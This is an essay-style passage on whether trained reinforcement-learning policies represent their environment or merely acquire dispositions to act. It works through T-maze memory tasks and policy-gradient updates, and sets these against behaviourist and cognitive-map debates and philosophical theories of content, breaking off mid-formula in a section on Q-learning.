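# Whether trained reinforcement learning policies represent their environment or only acquire dispositions to act

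## What a trained policy is and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated maze, and a number called the reward measures how well it did. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it collects more reward. The result is usually a neural network that acts well, although nobody specified how it should do so. Researchers disagree about how this training changes the network. Some think it only changes what the network is disposed to do in each situation. Others think it also creates internal states that carry information about the environment, and that the network acts well partly because of them.

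The word "reinforcement" favors the view that policies only acquire dispositions to act. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to the study of animal learning, where it refers to an event that makes a response more likely to occur again in the same situation. That definition doesn't cover anything the animal might know. But a modern system has a large network between the situation and the response, and the definition leaves open what happens inside the network.

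### The loop, and a corridor

At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent gets a reward and a new observation. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes the policy as the function that determines which action to perform given a set of observations and a history. The function usually gives a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. Haas adds that an agent may build a model of its environment to choose actions, but does not need to.

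How difficult a task is for a policy depends a good deal on what the agent can observe. An environment is fully observable if each observation shows the whole environment state, meaning the full situation the agent is in. In a partially observable environment, some of the state is hidden, so two different situations can look exactly alike to the agent.

The T-maze, a small task in use for more than twenty years, shows the difference. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether to turn left or right at the junction at the far end. Both directions are equally likely. The cue disappears after the first step, and the agent walks to the junction and turns. In this example, the correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits the task to a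 2001 paper by Bakker and uses a corridor of length ten. In that version, each observation is four binary digits: two give the cue and are set only at the start, one marks the corridor, and one marks the junction.

The environment state contains more than those digits. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) defines it as the agent's position and which of two maze layouts the agent is in. The layout determines where the treasure is. At the junction, the observation is identical in both layouts, so the agent can see its position but not which layout it is in. The 2025 benchmark also includes a fully observable version, in which the cue digits stay set all the way down the corridor, so the current observation is enough to tell the agent where the treasure is.

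In the ordinary version, a policy that responds only to the current observation has to treat both junctions alike. If it turns left with probability p, it succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is, so training cannot improve it. A policy that stores one bit from the first step to the last can succeed every time.

Policies keep such bits in different ways. A recurrent network has a hidden state, which is a set of activations it carries from one time step to the next. A transformer can instead look back over a window of recent steps, which works while the cue is still inside the window. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), two standard agents without working memory, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, learned nothing on a stylised T-maze once its length exceeded one. Newer architectures still face this constraint. *Decision Titan* (2026) tested models with a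 five-step window on a T-maze that required remembering the cue for six steps. The model with only the window failed, while the same design with an added long-term memory solved the task.

An agent can also solve this kind of task by storing the bit outside the network. If it could drift to the left wall after a left cue, it would only have to look at the wall later. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a T-maze that stops the agent from recording the cue in its own position. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) uses a harder task in the video game Doom, where the colour of a column indicates which objects to collect, and reports that an agent with no memory learned to keep the column in view. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* that a robot policy can encode what it needs in its own pose, and they use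 separate checks to detect this. In the corridor considered here, the agent can only walk forward until the junction, so it has to store the bit inside the network.

### What the update changes

Policy-gradient methods train such a network directly. Write θ for its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and π(a | o, h) for the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o with hidden state h. The agent plays an episode to the end. For each action it took, the algorithm then makes this change:

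θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | o, h)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a | o, h), is the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more probable in that situation. G is the return, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The baseline b is typically an estimate of the expected return from that step, and α is a small number that scales the change in the weights. The action becomes more likely if the return exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short, and the change grows with the difference. Suppose that left and right are equally likely at the junction, b is ½, α is 0.1, and the only weights are the policy's preferences for the two turns. One rewarded left turn then raises the probability of turning left from 50 per cent to about 51.

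No term in this formula is a label describing the environment, such as "the reward was in the left arm". In supervised learning, the network would receive the correct action, but here it receives only a score for the action it took.

But the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to all the weights, in every layer. The probability of the final turn depends on the last layer's activations, which depend on the layer before, and so on down to the input. In a recurrent network, the chain also runs back in time. The hidden state at the junction depends on the hidden state one step earlier, and so on back to when the cue was visible. The algorithm follows this chain and adjusts the weights according to how they contributed at each point.

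That is enough to produce the bit. At first the weights are random, and the two cues leave hidden states that differ slightly by chance. The policy's success rate is now ½ times the chance of turning left after a left cue, plus ½ times the chance of turning right after a right cue, and training can raise both. When a left turn after a left cue is rewarded, the update strengthens whatever in the hidden state made a left turn more likely, including the way the network processed the cue at step one. Rewarded right turns after right cues do the same for turning right. If training goes well, the two cues come to leave clearly different hidden states that last the length of the corridor, even though the reward has no term for memory.

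Training can go badly because the correction has to travel back through every intervening step. *Memo* (2025) used a T-maze with a corridor of 10,000 steps. Its hypothesis was that purely recurrent models would struggle especially, since they learn to retain the clue by sending gradients back through all 10,000 steps. Li and colleagues found a similar difficulty over much shorter delays in networks trained to imitate an expert. On a related memory benchmark, none of 32 runs that had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps passed their test.

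### Where information could sit, and who put it there

A policy's weights stay fixed once training ends and are the same in every episode, while its activations, the numbers the network computes from its inputs as it runs, change from step to step. In the corridor, the policy can store what holds across all episodes (the cue comes first, the junction last, and the rewarded turn matches the cue) only in its weights, and which cue appeared this time only in its activations. Someone who claims that a policy "knows the maze" could mean either kind of information, so it helps to ask which.

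It also matters whether the designers built a model of the environment into the system. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system has a component that predicts what the environment will do, which it can use to plan. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that this case is not mysterious, since the designers decided where the model is and how the system acquires it. A model-free method trains the policy without any component that is designed or explicitly trained to predict the environment. Many model-free methods also train a second output to estimate the return, for instance to serve as the baseline b, but that output is an expected score and does not describe any particular situation.

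"Model-free" therefore describes the training set-up, not the contents of the finished network. Li and colleagues mention reports of model-free agents that developed what look like internal representations of their surroundings, including "maps" in agents trained to navigate. The term is also hard to pin down as a label for kinds of agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field struggles to define "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely, although they grant that some precise definitions exist. They blame a habit of modelling environments in detail while treating the agent as little more than the means to a solution. They call this view behaviourist, and they want to balance it rather than reject it.

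Engineers usually call any layer's activations a representation of the input. The dispute is about a stronger sense of "representation", in which the activations stand for something in the environment. Haas quotes a definition of deep reinforcement learning on which the system solves its problem with representations that a deep network has learned. In the engineering sense, that is true of every deep policy, so it doesn't settle whether policies have representations in the stronger sense.

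### A fact remembered, or a turn already primed

So the policy that solves the corridor carries one bit. What is the bit about?

Researchers describe the cue in this task sometimes as a fact about the environment and sometimes as an instruction. In the 2025 benchmark, the cue in the first square shows which hallway the agent is in, and the agent has to remember it. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which strings many such corridors together and gives a new cue in each, the two cues mean "turn left" and "turn right". *Policy Gradient Algorithms with Monte Carlo Tree Learning for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which trains a recurrent policy on the task, likewise describes a signal that indicates whether the agent should go north or south. The researchers don't seem to have intended a distinction, and the wording makes no difference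 for a benchmark.

Li and colleagues come closest to making the second reading precise, by defining the memory a policy needs in terms of the behaviour it will have to produce. A policy needs to remember the difference between two histories only if they require different actions, now or later, and no future observation will reveal the difference in time. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. It needs two bits of memory while it waits, one after the grasp and none after the placement. In another task, an early measurement reveals an object's mass, out of as many as 512 possibilities, but the mass never affects which action the expert chooses. The trained policies carried at most 0.04 bit about the mass during the grasp and still mostly succeeded. Their memory kept only what action required, but the training objective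 penalised how much the memory carried, and the policies learned from an expert's actions rather than from reward. An ordinary policy has no such penalty and may keep more.

The definition does not decide the question for the corridor. The layout and the correct turn always go together there, so the policy can do the training task equally well by remembering either one, and its behaviour in that task looks the same in both cases.

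### The two accounts

Few authors use the names "reflexive" and "informational", which are labels here for two families of views.

On the reflexive account, training changes only the policy's dispositions to act, and those dispositions fully explain its abilities. The bit in the corridor is part of the mechanism by which an early stimulus produces a late response. Saying that the bit also stands for the position of the reward adds nothing to the explanation.

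On the informational account, a trained policy has internal states that carry information about the environment, and these states guide action because they carry that information. The policy turns the correct way because the bit tracks where the reward is. Some versions also say that the policy has a world model, which can mean internal structure that stands for the environment's present state, or can also include how actions change that state. Li and colleagues limit their definition to the present state and leave the effects of actions to later work.

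Both sides can agree that the bit exists and that the policy would fail without it. Their disagreement has practical consequences when conditions change, even though it may look like a dispute over words. Li and colleagues remark that the crucial question is often whether high performance has any chance of carrying over beyond the situations tested.

Suppose that in training the agent always walks east, so the north arm of the junction is always on its left. A designer then reroutes the corridor so that the agent sees the usual cue but reaches the junction walking west, with north on its right. If the bit is a primed left turn, the policy will turn left and end up in the south arm. If the bit stands for "the reward is in the north arm", the policy has the fact it needs to turn right, but it may still turn the wrong way. The rest of the network must also combine the bit with the direction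 of travel, and a policy that only ever walked east had no need to learn how. A wrong turn would therefore not show that the fact was missing, but a correct turn without any practice on the new route would be hard to explain with a primed left turn alone.

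## The reflexive account

The idea that training only primes responses comes from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by turning a button or pulling a loop, and timed their escapes. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he summarized such learning in the law of effect. Under this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur when it does. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

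The policy-gradient update has nearly the same form, with the return in place of satisfaction. Thorndike guessed that the connections are in the synapses between nerve cells, and that learning strengthens or weakens them.

Thorndike supplemented the law of effect with only a law of exercise, which holds that a connection grows stronger with use, and argued that to explain learning "no additional forces are needed". Neither law refers to anything the animal knows. He defined even satisfaction in terms of behaviour, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains, Thorndike's animals came, loosely speaking, to feel like making a certain response in a certain situation. They did not associate the situation with the satisfaction to come, or learn to expect anything.

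In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto apply this vocabulary to machines, writing that a policy corresponds to what psychologists would call a set of stimulus-response rules or associations. This describes only what a policy does, which is map situations to actions. In the next sentence they allow that the mapping may be a simple lookup table or may involve extensive computation such as search. In this sense, even a chess program that examines thousands of positions before each move has stimulus-response rules.

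### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who holds that a policy has only dispositions could mean any of three things.

The direct-response claim is that the policy has no internal states that track the environment between the stimulus and the response. The relay claim is that such states exist but are only links in a causal chain and don't represent anything. Dispositionalism is a theory of belief. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats believing something as nothing more than being disposed to do and experience certain kinds of things. On this view, the mechanism behind those dispositions is irrelevant to whether someone has a belief, but it may still contain representations.

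The direct-response claim is hard to defend when a task requires memory. In the corridor with the vanishing cue, a successful policy sometimes turns left and sometimes right, although the observation at the junction is always the same. Thorndike himself held that if an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, the animal must have changed. Here the difference is in the stored bit, which tracks the cue.

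Thorndike's explanations contain links of this kind. He considers a man who takes off his hat in church when he sees others do so. One habit leads from the sight of bare heads to the thought of taking off one's hat, and a second leads from that thought to the act. The thought is an inner state between stimulus and response, and Thorndike has no objection to it, provided habit explains both steps. At least in this passage, his theory fits the relay claim.

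### A score is not a description

The most direct argument for the reflexive account starts from the training signal:

1. Reinforcement learning changes a network only in response to reward.
2. Reward is a score for what the policy did, and it describes nothing in the environment.
3. Training cannot put information into a network that the training signal does not carry.
4. So training gives the network dispositions to act and no information about the environment.

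The first two premises are fair descriptions of the policy-gradient method. The third is false, because the network also receives observations, which carry much information about the environment. Reward only has to select among different ways of using them, so training can produce the bit in the corridor even though no part of the reward describes the layout. Similarly, natural selection produced eyes by acting on the number of offspring animals left, although that number doesn't describe light.

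At the junction, a recurrent policy's turn can depend on the layout only through its hidden state. Suppose both layouts are equally likely and the policy's success rate is s. Let H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s), the uncertainty in bits of an outcome with probability s. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the hidden state carries at least 1 − H(s) bits about the layout, however the policy reached that success rate. This minimum is zero at a success rate of 50 per cent, about 0.53 bits at 90 per cent, and one full bit at 100 per cent.

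This defeats the conclusion as it stands, but not the relay claim. Information in this technical sense is only correlation, and the bit correlates as well with the correct turn as with the layout. As long as the two always go together, reward cannot favour tracking one over the other, so the policy could have learned a shortcut.

### A table can be enough

In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, built a machine out of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box was for one position in the game and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To make a move, the operator found the box for the current position and drew a bead at random. After the game he added beads to the boxes he had used, or removed some, depending on the result. The machine improved with practice, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain by saying it understood the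 game.

The same reasoning extends to much harder tasks:

1. In a fully observable task with finitely many states, some optimal policy assigns one fixed action to each state.
2. A table with one row per state can store that policy.
3. A table has no internal states that stand for anything in the environment.
4. So optimal behaviour in such a task does not require internal states that stand for anything in the environment.

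The first premise is a textbook result. The function q*(s, a) gives the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. An optimal policy can always choose the action with the highest q*, and the table only needs to store that choice. The conclusion looks right as a claim about what optimal behaviour requires, but claiming that a trained network works like the table would take a further step.

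In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. They argue that a policy is fixed once training ends, and that the agent then chooses by looking up an action for the current state without reflection. They conclude that model-free agents are "purely System 1 thinkers" because they have no model of the world and cannot predict what their actions will change.

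Ashton and Franklin's main thesis is that a model-free agent can still act with intent, which matters to them because the law often defines a wrong by the intention behind it. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which a person intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The reward function supplies something like the desire, and training supplies something like the belief, since the action became more probable because it tended to bring the outcome about. They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, and they end by suggesting that a model-free agent may have intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. They locate in the policy's history much of what the informational account would look for inside the policy.

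Their paper is conceptual. They do not examine any trained network, and the newest work they cite is from 2022. Their claim that a model-free agent has no model rests largely on the label "model-free", which describes only the training set-up. They also acknowledge that the boundary between model-free and model-based methods is blurring, and that many psychologists dispute the theory of two systems.

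Lookup is a poor description of what a large network could be doing. A maze on a 20-by-20 grid, where each cell is either open or a wall, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible layouts, or roughly 10¹²⁰, so a policy that can solve new ones drawn at random cannot have a table row for each. It must compute its action from features that different mazes share, and the argument from tables does not show which ones. Michie's machine also had a human operator who looked at the board and found the right matchbox, whereas a network that receives an image has to do the equivalent work itself.

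The argument is also limited to fully observable tasks. In the corridor, a successful table would need one row for each history of observations, and something would have to store that history.

### No richer than necessary

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Applying this rule to trained policies gives an argument against attributing representations to them. The first premise is that we should not explain behaviour by richer internal states than it requires. The second is that dispositions strengthened by reward are enough to explain what trained policies do.

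Thorndike used an argument of this type against the view, held by most writers of his time, that children learn to talk by imitation, as if hearing a word were enough to make a child say it. He pointed out that children babble all sorts of sounds anyway, and that the people around them reward the ones that resemble words. If that is enough to get speech started, there is no need to assume a separate power of imitation.

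Whether dispositions are enough depends on which behaviour one has to explain, and the second premise can become trivially true, because whatever a system does, it was disposed to do. In the rerouted corridor, the agent reaches the junction from the opposite side and a left turn no longer leads to the reward. If the agent turns right, a defender of the reflexive account can say that it was disposed to turn right after that cue when it arrived from that side. But the agent never practised this, so reward cannot have strengthened that particular response. If the agent also succeeded on other unpractised routes, each success would need another disposition with no training history of its own. A single state that tracks where the reward is, together with a general way of using it, would explain all of these successes, so parsimony would count against the reflexive account.

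Morgan's rule also suits researchers who can only observe behaviour. Researchers studying a network can record and change any activation, so they have less need to assume the simplest explanation. The rule still works as a default. If a policy fails whenever its task changes slightly, there is no reason to credit it with more than the responses it learned in training.

### Robots, a steam engine and simple minds

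A wider tradition doubts that even animals and people need representations for much of what they do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came to this view through engineering. His 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation" describes mobile robots built in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, another makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places. The layers share no central map of where things are. Brooks recommended using the world as its own model, because a robot that needs a fact about its surroundings can sense them again.

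Brooks was attacking the kind of model that artificial intelligence researchers then took for granted, in which each object in the world has its own entry that the system keeps up to date. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares Brooks's title, quotes his later remark that critics often took him to advocate "absolutely no representation". Brooks rejected this reading and allowed that a layer could contain a partial model of the things relevant to it. His approach works best when the sensors can supply the missing fact at the moment of action, which they can't do in the corridor.

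In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that cognition might resemble a Watt governor more than a computer. The governor keeps a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed as the load and steam pressure change. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. This slows the engine, so the balls sink and the valve opens again.

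A computer could do this job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The governor goes through no such steps. Van Gelder described the arms with one equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the engine, n a constant for the gearing, g the pull of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The angle affects the valve, which affects the speed, so the angle and the speed continuously change each other. Van Gelder argued that this description explains the governor completely without treating anything in it as a representation. The angle correlates with the speed, but many things correlate without representing each other. The correlation is also exact only while the speed is steady.

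William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. His case has some force, since the valve responds to the speed only through the angle, and Watt's engine has the arms in order to convey the speed to the valve. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) goes further and reinterprets the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that describes systems as acting to keep what they sense in line with what they predict. This may not help the case for representation, though, because if two balls on a spindle can count as making predictions, the description may reveal more about the person who gives it than about the device, as the title suggests.

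Isaac argues that critics of representation rely too heavily on intuitions about devices as simple as the governor. As a better example, he proposes the MONIAC, a computer that modelled a national economy with flowing water. Like the governor, it is a continuous physical system with no symbols. Isaac concludes that explanations of cognition will have to identify representations.

The governor's arms follow the engine only while the gears connect them, whereas the remembered bit in the corridor lasts after the cue has gone. That brings the bit closer to standing in for something absent, but perhaps not close enough. A lit fuse also carries the effect of an early event to a later one, and there is no need to say that the fuse represents the match.

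Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin give the relay claim a more general basis. They defend radical enactivism, the view that basic perception and skilled action involve no content, where content is whatever makes a state accurate or inaccurate. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, in the sense that their number varies with its age, but they are not true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that no natural science has shown how to get from this kind of information to content, which they call the hard problem of content. They accept that people who have mastered language and other social practices have thoughts with content.

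On Hutto and Myin's view, the hidden state in the corridor could carry a full bit about the layout without representing it. An obvious reply is that the bit can be wrong. If noise flips it halfway down the corridor, the agent turns the wrong way, and the mismatch between the bit and the layout seems to explain why. Hutto and Myin can answer that only an observer calls this a mistake, and that inside the network one cause replaced another. Who is right depends on whether training can give the bit a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on an observer, and therefore on what counts as a representation.

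Brooks wrote about robots that he and his colleagues had wired up by hand, and van Gelder, Hutto and Myin wrote about natural minds, so none of their arguments was based on large trained networks. Ashton and Franklin do discuss trained policies, and their talk of lookup comes closest to the direct-response claim, but they don't support it with measurements of a network. Taken literally for a deep network, the direct-response claim would mean that no layer between the input and the output tracks anything in the environment. The relay claim is much easier to defend, because it is compatible with whatever correlations researchers find.

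### Belief without a particular mechanism

Schwitzgebel uses dispositionalism to answer a different question. In his example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to look there when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to be surprised if the fridge is empty, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions a dispositional stereotype, and holds that to believe something is to fit its stereotype closely enough. No single disposition is necessary, so a stingy host can believe there is beer in the fridge without being disposed to offer it to guests. When someone fits the stereotype only partly, there is no simple yes or no answer to whether they have the belief.

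He does not object to representations as such, and finds it very plausible that the visual cortex contains them. But he would still credit aliens with beliefs if they acted and felt exactly as we do, even if their internal mechanisms were quite different.

His account gives only limited support to the claim that policies have beliefs. He includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, in the stereotype for a belief, alongside dispositions to act and to draw conclusions. A navigation policy could lack the conscious experiences even if it fit the rest of the stereotype perfectly. The behavioural part is also hard to satisfy. An agent that believed the reward was in the north arm would tend to head north from whichever side it arrived, so a policy that only turns left on its usual route fits very little of the stereotype.

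Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how reliably the disposition shows itself under given conditions, and robustness is how wide a range of conditions brings it out. A dog that always sits for its master and never for anyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a robust one. Similarly, a policy that scores perfectly in the corridor where it trained could have a strong disposition that is not robust.

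Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in holding that being intelligent is nothing more than having a rich array of dispositions. Ryle counted silent mental arithmetic as behaviour. Kasirzadeh and McGeer still expect the dispositions of animals and machines to have causes in how these are built, just as a vase is fragile because of its molecular structure. A dispositionalist who sees a policy turn the correct way on a route it has never taken can therefore ask what in the network made it do so, and the cause could be a state that carries information about where the reward is.

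## The informational account

In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists had a similar argument about rats. Clark Hull developed Thorndike's ideas into a mathematical theory of habits. Edward Tolman thought that a rat in a maze also learns the maze's layout and what to expect in each part of it, and uses this knowledge to get what it wants. The informational account is much the same claim about trained policies.

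### Rats in mazes

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food and improved only a little. The third group found no food until the eleventh day. From the next day, it made about as few errors as the rats that had found food all along. One meal seems too little to teach a rat fourteen correct turns. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the maze during the unrewarded days and had no reason to show it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

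*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a related experiment without a maze. Thirsty rats learn to press a lever, some for water and others for a sodium solution. The experimenter later deprives them of salt and stops delivering either liquid. The rats that had worked for sodium now press more than the others, although salt was irrelevant to them when they learned to press. They had apparently learned what the lever delivered, not only that pressing it was worthwhile.

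A plain policy-gradient agent would fail the 1930 test. Without reward, the return G is zero and the baseline b settles at zero, so an update proportional to G − b leaves the weights unchanged. But a recurrent policy trained on thousands of different mazes might pass. It could explore a new maze, keep the layout in its hidden state, and use it once food appeared, in which case the latent learning would take place in the activations.

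Tolman also tested rats on routes they had never taken. In his "sunburst" experiment of 1946, rats learned an indirect path to food, then found it blocked and a fan of new paths open. The most popular new path, chosen by about a third of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been. However, the rats may have headed for a lamp near the goal. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* warns that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, so the result is easily mistaken for an undisputed fact.

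Another maze, with four arms in a cross, allowed almost the same test as the rerouted corridor. A rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm, on its right. The experimenter then starts it from the south. If it has learned to turn right, it will go east, and if it has learned where the food is, it will turn left and go west. Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that laboratories using such mazes got conflicting results for about a decade. Rats tended to go to the place when there was plenty to see around the maze, and to repeat the turn when there was little. In later experiments, most rats went to the place after limited training but repeated the turn after extensive training. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners, and use whatever cues are available.

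### Tolman's map and Hull's answer

In his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", Tolman compared his opponents' picture of the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming calls from the senses to outgoing messages to the muscles. He thought the brain was more like a map control room, where incoming signals contribute to a tentative map of routes and relationships that determines the response. He distinguished a narrow "strip map", which gets the rat from one point to another but doesn't help it from a new starting point, from a broad map, which lets it take shortcuts. Tolman thought that brain damage, too few cues, too much repetition of one path and overly strong motivation all favoured strip maps.

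Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman used the map as a metaphor for the causal relationships that psychology studies, and that he did not mean that rats have mental representations of space, although most later writers have read him that way. Tolman rarely mentioned maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career, and continued to describe his theoretical concepts as "merely an aid to thinking". Two contemporaries, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, complained that the map was a metaphor that covered gaps in his theory, although they granted that his experiments posed problems for his rivals. So Tolman's experiments support the informational account better than his authority does.

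Hull's school explained apparent expectations as chains of stimuli and responses, some of them internal. *Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes a rat that has often eaten at the end of a maze and begins to salivate and chew before it gets there. These small movements produce sensations, and each sensation serves as a stimulus for the next response, which brings the rat to the next part of the maze.

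Defenders of habit could also question whether the unfed rats had gone without reward. These rats improved a little, so perhaps exploring the maze, or leaving it at the end of each run, was mildly rewarding. The food would then have given the rats a stronger motive to use habits they already had. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, calls it a persistent error to say that these experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement.

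Still, Hull's answer explains the rat's behaviour by an internal state that occurs before the rat reaches the food and helps guide it there. This concedes the relay claim from the previous section but leaves open whether such a state represents anything.

### From information to content

Radical enactivists hold that correlation never amounts to content. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea agree that correlation alone isn't enough, but they think a state can have content depending on how it came about and what the system uses it for.

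Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Pecking in that state brings palatable food, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. On Dretske's theory, an internal state R represents a feature E of the environment if three things are true:

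1. R correlates with E.
2. The system learns to produce some behaviour when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

The remembered bit in the corridor meets these conditions. It correlates with the layout, the policy learns to turn left or right depending on it, and training strengthened that link because the correlation made the turns earn reward. If noise later flips the bit, the policy is in a state that training recruited to indicate one layout while the corridor has the other. The bit therefore has a standard of correctness that comes from its history and doesn't depend on an observer. Hutto and Myin would still deny that such a history amounts to content. But they could no longer say that only an observer makes the flipped bit a mistake, unless they also reject functions that come from learning.

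Dretske's theory does not fit trained policies perfectly. The bird could see red before it learned anything about pellets, whereas training has to build much of the policy's bit while also connecting it to action. Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

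Millikan pays more attention to the part of the system that uses a state. On her theory, a state describes whatever must be true for that part to do its job in the normal way. Her 1995 paper "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" is about states that describe and direct at once. A honeybee's dance, for example, shows other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there. They don't need to combine a fact about nectar with a separate desire for it. Millikan regards such states as more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands.

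In the corridor, the later layers of the network use the bit, and their function is to produce a turn that earns reward. When the bit produces a left turn, that turn earns reward only if the reward is on the left. So the bit means something like "reward on the left, turn left", which combines a description with a command. Either part can fail without the other. If noise flips the bit, the description is false, although the policy may still carry out the command. If a robot with a correct bit slips on the floor, the description is true, but the robot does not carry out the command.

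In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea asks which correlation explains the system's success. The bit correlates with the cue, the layout and the coming turn. Its correlation with the cue helps only because the cue correlates with the layout, so the layout is the better candidate for what the bit represents. But if the agent always arrives walking east, "the reward is in the north arm" and "the reward is on the left" explain its success equally well, so on Shea's theory there may be no fact about which of them the bit represents.

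Shea also looks for representations in systems that robustly produce an outcome across a range of circumstances, and in which evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised the behaviour because it produced that outcome. A policy that has learned to reach the reward from many directions is a much better candidate than one trained in a single corridor, which hardly qualifies. The variety would also reduce the ambiguity about what the policy's states represent.

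### Representing what an action is worth

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, defend representations against Hutto and Myin in another way. The enactivists' favourite example is someone chasing and grasping a leaf that swirls in the wind, which they think requires no representation of the leaf. Rusanen and colleagues reply that the enactivists treat a representation as a kind of percept, a state that reports how things are. Models of action control in reinforcement learning contain something else. In simplified notation, such a model chooses the action

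a* = argmaxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where s is the current state, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. The sum covers all possible next states. To use this rule, a system needs estimates of value, V, and a forward model, P, which predicts what each action would lead to. Rusanen and colleagues argue that both are representations. They stand in for the outcomes of actions, including outcomes that don't exist yet and so cannot be causing anything.

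This supports the informational account less than it may seem to. Rusanen and colleagues say that the forward model represents the algorithm's "synthetic environment", meaning the states its designer has defined, and not real hands or leaves. The system's success depends on reward, not on whether it describes the world correctly. They quote the developers of MuZero, a game-playing system, who say that their network's hidden states need not match the true state of the environment. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021), a companion article, says only that reinforcement learning "can be given a representational interpretation". A policy trained by policy gradient may also contain no forward model, so this interpretation does not establish what is inside it.

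Rusanen and colleagues may concede too much about accuracy, though. A value estimate is a prediction of future reward, so it can be too high or too low. Many learning algorithms compare the estimate with what happens next and correct it. The estimate therefore has a standard of correctness, although that standard concerns expected reward rather than where the walls are.

### Agency without a model

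Butlin is mainly interested in agency, and says his 2022 paper is not about representations. He points out that Dretske's conditions also fit AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's internal "panda" pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects the pattern to the right label because of that correlation. But AlexNet pursues no goal, so Butlin concludes that agency requires more than Dretske's conditions. For agency, he says, the learning process must also be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and must favour outputs that contribute to success over a whole episode.

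Q-learning, a model-free method, meets this requirement. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

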